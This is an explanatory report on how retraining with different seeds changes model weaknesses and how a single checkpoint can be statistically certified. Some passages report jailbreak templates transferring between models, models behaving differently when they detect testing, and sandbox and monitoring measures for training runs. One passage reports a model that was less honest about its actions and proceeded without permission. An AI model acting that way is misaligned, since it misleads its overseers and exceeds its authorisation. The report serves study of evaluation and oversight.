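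Using the same seed number does very little to make models agree. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, with its original seed, starting weights and data order. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did. So the first pair in the table shares a particular set of pretrained weights, which nobody could recover by training again from the same seed.

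For someone attacking or testing a model, changing the pretraining seed has a moderate effect. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on another. A model from the same pretraining run failed at 99.4% of the first model's rate, and a model from a different run on the same text failed at 93.1% of that rate. Most strong jailbreaks therefore carry over, but the best attack often differs between models. The best of 91 attack templates remained the best in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run and in 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

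A correlation doesn't measure how often a model fails overall. The overall failure rate depended more on the training text, which accounted for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. The intervals around these shares are wide. A developer could lower the average failure rate by choosing better text without knowing which prompts the next model would fail on.

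In McCoy's results, by contrast, fine-tuning alone was enough to make the models differ. Here, repeating only the safety training gives models with almost the same weak points, so a developer who did that would badly underestimate how much full training runs vary. But the difference between the stages may be less clear-cut. Chang and colleagues cite another experiment from 2026 in which branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of the text refused differently after identical safety training. All these models are also very small by current standards.

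### What the remedies leave open

In principle, a developer can reduce underspecification by adding a requirement that only some of the equally accurate models meet. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time of day and got the same held-out performance. They also cite work that reduced gender correlations in BERT-based models with little or no loss of accuracy. They conjecture that added requirements should normally have little effect on accuracy when underspecification is the main problem. If a requirement does lower held-out accuracy, the model was probably using a cue that helps on the training distribution, and the failure is at least partly structural.

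Each requirement constrains only the behaviour it specifies. A kidney model that ignores the time of day can still base its predictions on which blood tests the staff ordered. The developer must also know which behaviours to specify, and nobody can list every behaviour that matters for a general-purpose language model.

Another approach is to search for models that differ. Changing the seed finds only those that the procedure happens to return, so D'Amour and colleagues call for methods that explore the set of equally accurate models more systematically. Their 1,000 genetic models, each deliberately given a different set of inputs, are a simple example. Such a collection shows which predictions the data don't determine, but it gives no reason to prefer one model over another.

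A developer could combine the models instead of choosing one. Ensembles are good at flagging unfamiliar inputs because their members tend to disagree on them, and a system could pass those inputs to a person. Voting is less reliable for getting the right answer. On the sentences with subject and object swapped, McCoy's 100 models were right 19% of the time on average. A majority vote is right only when at least half the models are, so it could be right on at most 38% of these sentences, while the best single model was right on 66%. On passives, nearly all the models gave the same wrong answer, so their agreement would have hidden the problem. Averaging the weights of models from the two basins works badly because the average lands on the barrier between them.

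The remaining option is to train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This can work well when the differences are as large as they were on HANS, provided the developer confirms the winner's score on fresh examples. Choosing a model this way does little for behaviours outside the test. D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related. If two tests have a correlation of 0.1 and the scores follow bell curves, the best of 100 models on the first test will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that test, but only about 0.25 on the second.

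Some weaknesses are also peculiar to one run, so a test that the developer chooses before training is unlikely to find them. D'Amour and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple network whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. Two models with different random draws of that layer have nearly the same error on ordinary inputs. But for either model, adding a particular small shift to every input roughly triples its error while hardly affecting the other model. Finding this shift requires knowing the random weights. The changing rank of the attack templates suggests that in language models, too, a search for the worst jailbreak has to start again with each new pretraining run.

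## Certifying one checkpoint

Two equally accurate models can have different weak points, but a developer who deploys only one can test it directly. The result is a certificate, which is a stated bound on that model's failures together with the evidence, assumptions and input distribution behind it. Producing one doesn't require repeated training runs, because the certificate doesn't cover the other models the training procedure could have returned.

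### What a certificate has to state

Suppose a bank wants to certify a model that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Its certificate might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A digital fingerprint of the saved file | Several checkpoints may share one product name |
| Answering settings | Instructions, tools, temperature, number format, hardware | The same weights can behave differently under other settings |
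| Inputs | A random sample of the questions customers asked in March | The bound covers no other distribution |
| Failure | A reviewer finds a wrong amount or date in the answer | Another definition gives another rate |
| Bound | At most 1% of answers fail | A clean test does not show a rate of zero |
| Confidence | 95%, over the draw of the test questions | The sample may have been lucky |
| Selection | The best of 20 checkpoints on the same questions | The winner's score tends to be too good |

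A definition of failure has to specify the unit being counted, such as an answer or a conversation. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of failure, about 18% of conversations with 20 answers contain at least one failure. A reviewer who overlooks one failure in five raises the upper bound on the failure rate that a test can support, for example from 1% to 1.25%.

This method is impractical for certifying very low failure rates. By the binomial bound, certifying a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million tests without a failure, compared with 299 for a rate below 1%.

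### Why the training history does not matter

The binomial bound requires test inputs that are drawn independently from the stated distribution and had no influence on the model. Once the weights are fixed, each test is then an independent trial that fails with probability R(f). For any model that training returns, the method gives a false bound for at most 5% of test samples. This holds even if the training data was biased or an attacker planted examples in it, so a bad model would still tend to fail the test.

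Certifying a checkpoint is useful when a method's theory covers only an ideal version of it. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to run experiments, decide when to stop and recommend an answer, such as the place where the soil contains the most copper. The paper proves that an ideal policy gives a good enough answer with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over tasks from a known distribution. The trained networks only approximate that policy, but anyone with the simulator used in training could freeze them and certify them on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

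Tests are no longer fresh if the questions leak into the training data. Test results can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than in real use. The test inputs then differ from real inputs in a way that affects the failure rate, and running more of the same tests will not fix this.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 299 inputs and deploys one that never failed. If every checkpoint has a true failure rate just above 1%, each has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the checkpoints fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If they all fail on the same inputs, that chance is still 5%.

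The developer rarely knows how much the failures overlap, but the union bound covers every case. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. To keep the total at 5%, the developer allows each of the 20 checkpoints a 0.25% chance of a false certificate. The number of clean tests n must then satisfy

0.99^n ≤ 0.05 / 20,

which gives 597 instead of 299. The developer can deploy any checkpoint that passes all 597, for whatever reason. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates:

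| Candidate checkpoints | Clean tests needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 20 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 |

The developer can also choose a checkpoint on one set of inputs and certify it on another. Then 299 tests without a failure on the second set are enough, however many candidates there were. If the chosen checkpoint fails and the developer tests the runner-up, the allowed 5% chance of error must be split between the two attempts.

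Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for companies that fine-tune models for customers. The company trains several models, picks the best, and then uses data that played no part in the choice to confirm that this model meets the customer's minimum score. They warn that this check covers the delivered model but hides how many other runs failed. The customer therefore can't tell whether the training recipe is reliable enough to use again.

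Extending a test after a disappointing result is also a form of selection. Suppose a developer plans 299 tests, which support a 1% bound if none fail, but sees one failure and continues to 473, which support the same bound with one failure. Each rule alone has an error rate of at most 5%, but using both in this way certifies a model with a 1% failure rate about 7.6% of the time. The same problem arises when someone adds training runs after an inconclusive result. Choi and colleagues solve it by dividing δ among the planned verdicts before the first run.

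### Certificates during training

A developer may want to certify checkpoints while training continues, without knowing how many there will be. If training stops as soon as a checkpoint passes, each new test is another chance for a checkpoint to pass by luck. If every checkpoint has a failure rate just above 1% and each is tested on 299 fresh inputs, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 tests will find no failures.

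The sequential version of the union bound gives each later checkpoint a smaller share of δ. One simple choice for checkpoint number t is

δₜ = δ / (t(t + 1)).

Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), the shares never add up to more than δ. At δ = 5%, each checkpoint needs this many clean tests for a 1% bound:

| Checkpoint | Share of δ | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 477 |
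| 5th | 0.17% | 637 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 766 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 900 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 1,216 |

With at least 95% probability, every certificate from the run is then true, however long the run lasts and whatever makes the developer stop. The twentieth checkpoint needs 900 clean tests, compared with 597 if the developer had planned for exactly 20 checkpoints.

If engineers look at a checkpoint's test failures and adjust the training data, the old test inputs have influenced every later checkpoint, so each one needs new inputs. Testing 20 checkpoints this way takes about 14,700 inputs in total. If training ignores the test results, the same 900 inputs can be used for all 20.

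Each certificate still covers only its own checkpoint, so even after nineteen checkpoints pass, further training could produce one that fails.

### Proofs about one network

For small networks, a certificate can rest on a proof instead of a sample. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied how much the available proofs depend on the seed. They trained ten four-layer image classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ten more to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. For each network, they took 100 test images and tried to prove that no small alteration could change its answer. In symbols, for an image x and a limit ε, they wanted to show that

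f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all the allowed alterations at once. If these bounds are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller cases. It had five minutes per image, so an image without a proof may have a harmful alteration, or the verifier may have run out of time.

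The networks in each group had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. The share of images with a proof varied far more:

| Images | Limit ε | Average share with a proof | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
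| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Le and Cao report a gap of 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

The contrast with accuracy arises partly because the researchers stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached a threshold (99.4% for MNIST), which kept the accuracies close together. The networks probably also trained for different lengths of time, which could affect how easy they are to verify.

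The MNIST spread reflects real differences between the networks. Chance alone could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points if each network's results on the 100 images were independent. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with correlations of at least 0.966.

The Mars results are less clear. At five of the six limits tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not far above what chance could produce. The correlation between the two halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new images. But with only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.8.

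A developer might respond by training ten networks and deploying the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after seeing the verification results. They add that a large gain from changing the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem.

These objections do not affect the proofs. If no allowed alteration changes a network's answer on an image, this is true whether the developer trained one network or a thousand. The proof does not rely on a random sample being representative, so there is no failure probability δ to divide among the networks. A developer who needs robustness on exactly those 100 images can pick the best seed without invalidating the proof.

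Selection does matter for claims about other images. Suppose the best of ten networks has proofs for 95 of 100 randomly drawn images. If it were the only candidate, the developer could state with 95% confidence that at most 10.2% of new images would lack a proof. Because it was chosen from ten, the union bound raises that limit to 13.5%. Both limits require images that had no part in training. Le and Cao used the first 100 images of the test set, but they had also used accuracy on that test set to decide when to stop training.

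The best seed's result is also weak evidence about the training method. Le and Cao list 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest gain in each paper is between 2 and 9.85 points, which is less than the largest standard deviation Le and Cao found on either of their own data sets. But Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, while many of the 11 papers used training designed to make networks easy to certify. The spread between seeds may be much smaller for those networks, and checking this would require repeating the methods with several seeds.

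A proof of this kind shows that the network's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. The Mars networks, for example, are only about 84% accurate. The proof may also cover only exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. Le and Cao cite a benchmark on rounding errors in which 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

### Inputs outside the certificate

A bound on the failure rate covers an average over the stated inputs. If the failures are concentrated in a rare kind of input, and that kind becomes common, the average rises although the model has not changed. Suppose no input is more than B times as common in use as in the test. Then

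failure rate in use ≤ B × failure rate in the test distribution.

With B = 10, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% on the test distribution guarantees only a rate of at most 10% in use. To guarantee 1% in use, the developer would have to certify 0.1% on the test distribution, which takes 2,995 tests without a failure instead of 299.

No finite B exists if some inputs in use could never have appeared in the test. Suppose 5% of a hospital's images will come from a new type of camera, and the rest will resemble the test images. The model could fail on every image from the new camera, so a 1% certificate guarantees only that the overall failure rate is at most 5.95%.

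Pournaderi and Xiang's result for split conformal prediction has a variant that requires a limit on the average squared ratio instead of the maximum ratio. This allows a few inputs to become very much more common, but raising the confidence from 90% to 99% then makes the allowance for error ten times as large, compared with less than 1.3 times when there is a maximum ratio. Every input that can occur in use must still be possible in the calibration data.

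If a developer can name the groups of inputs that matter, testing each group separately gives better protection. With ten groups, bounding the failure rate at 1% in every group with 95% overall confidence takes 528 tests per group without a failure. The bound then holds whatever the proportions of the ten groups, provided the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same.

Developers can't always name the groups in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on a task for a long time. The company observed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. A certificate based on the old evaluations could have been correct about the tasks they contained and still not have covered the new failures.

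Stress tests on sibling models from other runs of the same procedure cannot fill such gaps, because equally accurate siblings can differ as widely as McCoy's 100 models did on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Good results from siblings can justify a higher prior probability that this model is good too, but the developer still has to run the stress test on the checkpoint it will deploy.

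### Changes that void a certificate

Any change to the function from inputs to answers creates a model that nobody has tested:

| Change | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|
| Different hardware, software or batch size | It holds if the answers stay identical or the stated settings include the new ones |
| New instructions, tools or temperature | The developer has to test again |
| Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits | The developer has to test again or compare the two versions |
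| Fine-tuning | The developer has to test again |
| Retraining, even with the same seed | The developer has to test again unless the weights are identical |

A comparison can replace a new test when the change is small. Let f be the certified model and f′ the altered one. If f′ fails where f does not, their answers must differ, so

R(f′) ≤ R(f) + the probability that f′ and f give different answers.

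Suppose f is certified, with 95% confidence, to fail on at most 1% of inputs, and a quantised version gives the same answers as f on 299 fresh inputs. With 95% confidence, the two differ on at most 1% of inputs. The quantised version therefore fails on at most 2% of inputs, with 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. This check takes as many inputs as a new test, but nobody has to judge whether the answers are right. It would not work well after fine-tuning, which usually aims to change many answers.

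An update can also be worse than the model it replaces. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview about OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A certificate for the earlier model would not have covered this one, despite the similar name.

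Small tests often can't show whether two checkpoints differ. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. One succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10.

If both checkpoints had the same chance of success, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts. A gap of three or more would then occur 37% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The results don't show that the checkpoints are equally capable either, because the second one's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower than the first's to 60 points higher. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference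 at the usual 5% significance level.

A certificate for a dangerous ability gives an upper bound on how often the model succeeds. With 95% confidence, the success rate is at most 61% for a checkpoint that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and at most 85% for one that succeeds in 6 of 10. Someone deploying the second checkpoint has to use the 85% bound. Bounds measured on this cyber range apply only to it, however many attempts the institute makes.

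### Decisions before training ends

A developer deciding whether to start or continue a training run cannot yet test the weights it will produce. The developer therefore needs a claim about what the procedure is likely to produce, or about safeguards that would work whatever it produced.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever scores well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea to training but treats it as an aspiration, conceding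 that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The proposal combines several kinds of evidence. It covers reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To make a bad model less likely, people and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws, and the scoring penalises attempts to exploit the tests. Under the proposal, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. These steps may well reduce the share of bad runs, but none of them measures that share.

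Other measures are meant to limit the harm if the model is bad. The model works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach, while a monitoring system looks for misaligned actions and can pause the run. This part of the argument can hold even if training went badly, as long as the sandbox withstands whatever the model has become able to do. A test with an early checkpoint may therefore not show that the sandbox will contain a later one. OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox repeatedly with checkpoints from frontier runs, so that the tests use models closer to the one in training.

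卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language article, describes how people would review the safety case. A second staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then examine the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company pauses every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers investigate how training led to the misbehaviour, for example by removing one element of training to see what changes. Such experiments provide direct evidence about the procedure, which tests of one checkpoint cannot.

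By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Reviews between stages shorten the period each prediction has to cover, because the developer can test the current checkpoint before allowing the next stage.

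thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, will assess a similar mixture of four claims about OpenAI's models, with access to selected checkpoints and training data. The first, about the procedure, is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The second and third, about particular models, are that strong tests do not bring out subversion and that the models have not attempted it in internal use. The fourth, about monitoring, is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. If a checkpoint showed no subversion in tests, that would support the second claim but would not establish the first, because a procedure that rewards subversion might still have produced a harmless model this time.

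### Approving future updates

Regulators face the same problem when they approve updates in advance. Choi and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The plan sets out future modifications, such as retraining, with a protocol for making them and criteria for accepting the results. Updates that follow the plan need no new marketing submission. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the manufacturer record any update that fails the criteria and not put it into use.

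The regulator is therefore approving a procedure that consists of retraining and a check. How well it works depends on both parts. Suppose a plan allows 20 updates, and each must pass 299 fresh tests without a failure. A bad update, with a failure rate just above 1%, passes about 5% of the time:

| Share of updates that are bad | Chance that at least one of 20 is bad and passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% |
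| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 64% |

If nobody knows the share of bad updates, the regulator can require each update to pass more tests than the last, as with checkpoints during training. Raising the requirement from 368 clean tests for the first update to 900 for the twentieth keeps the chance of accepting any bad update to at most 5%, even if all 20 are bad. But stricter checks can't ensure that there will be good updates, so a manufacturer that promises to keep a device up to date also needs evidence about how often retraining works.

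That evidence has to come from data like those in the planned updates. The BERT-base recipe that never failed on its original task failed in 5 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues adapted it to summaries. None of the eight recipes they adapted to new tasks met their requirement of at most 10% failed runs. A plan that allows each hospital to retrain the model on its own patients' data would need results from several hospitals, or a check at each one.

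Choi and colleagues explain that, from December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy users can expect. Retraining that the provider planned for in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. Choi and colleagues therefore interpret the declared accuracy of a system that will be retrained as a property of the training procedure, because the accuracy of one checkpoint does not establish the accuracy of the next. The Act does not prescribe how to measure accuracy. Choi and colleagues suggest adding an upper bound on the share of training runs that fall below a stated score, while still checking each new model before use.
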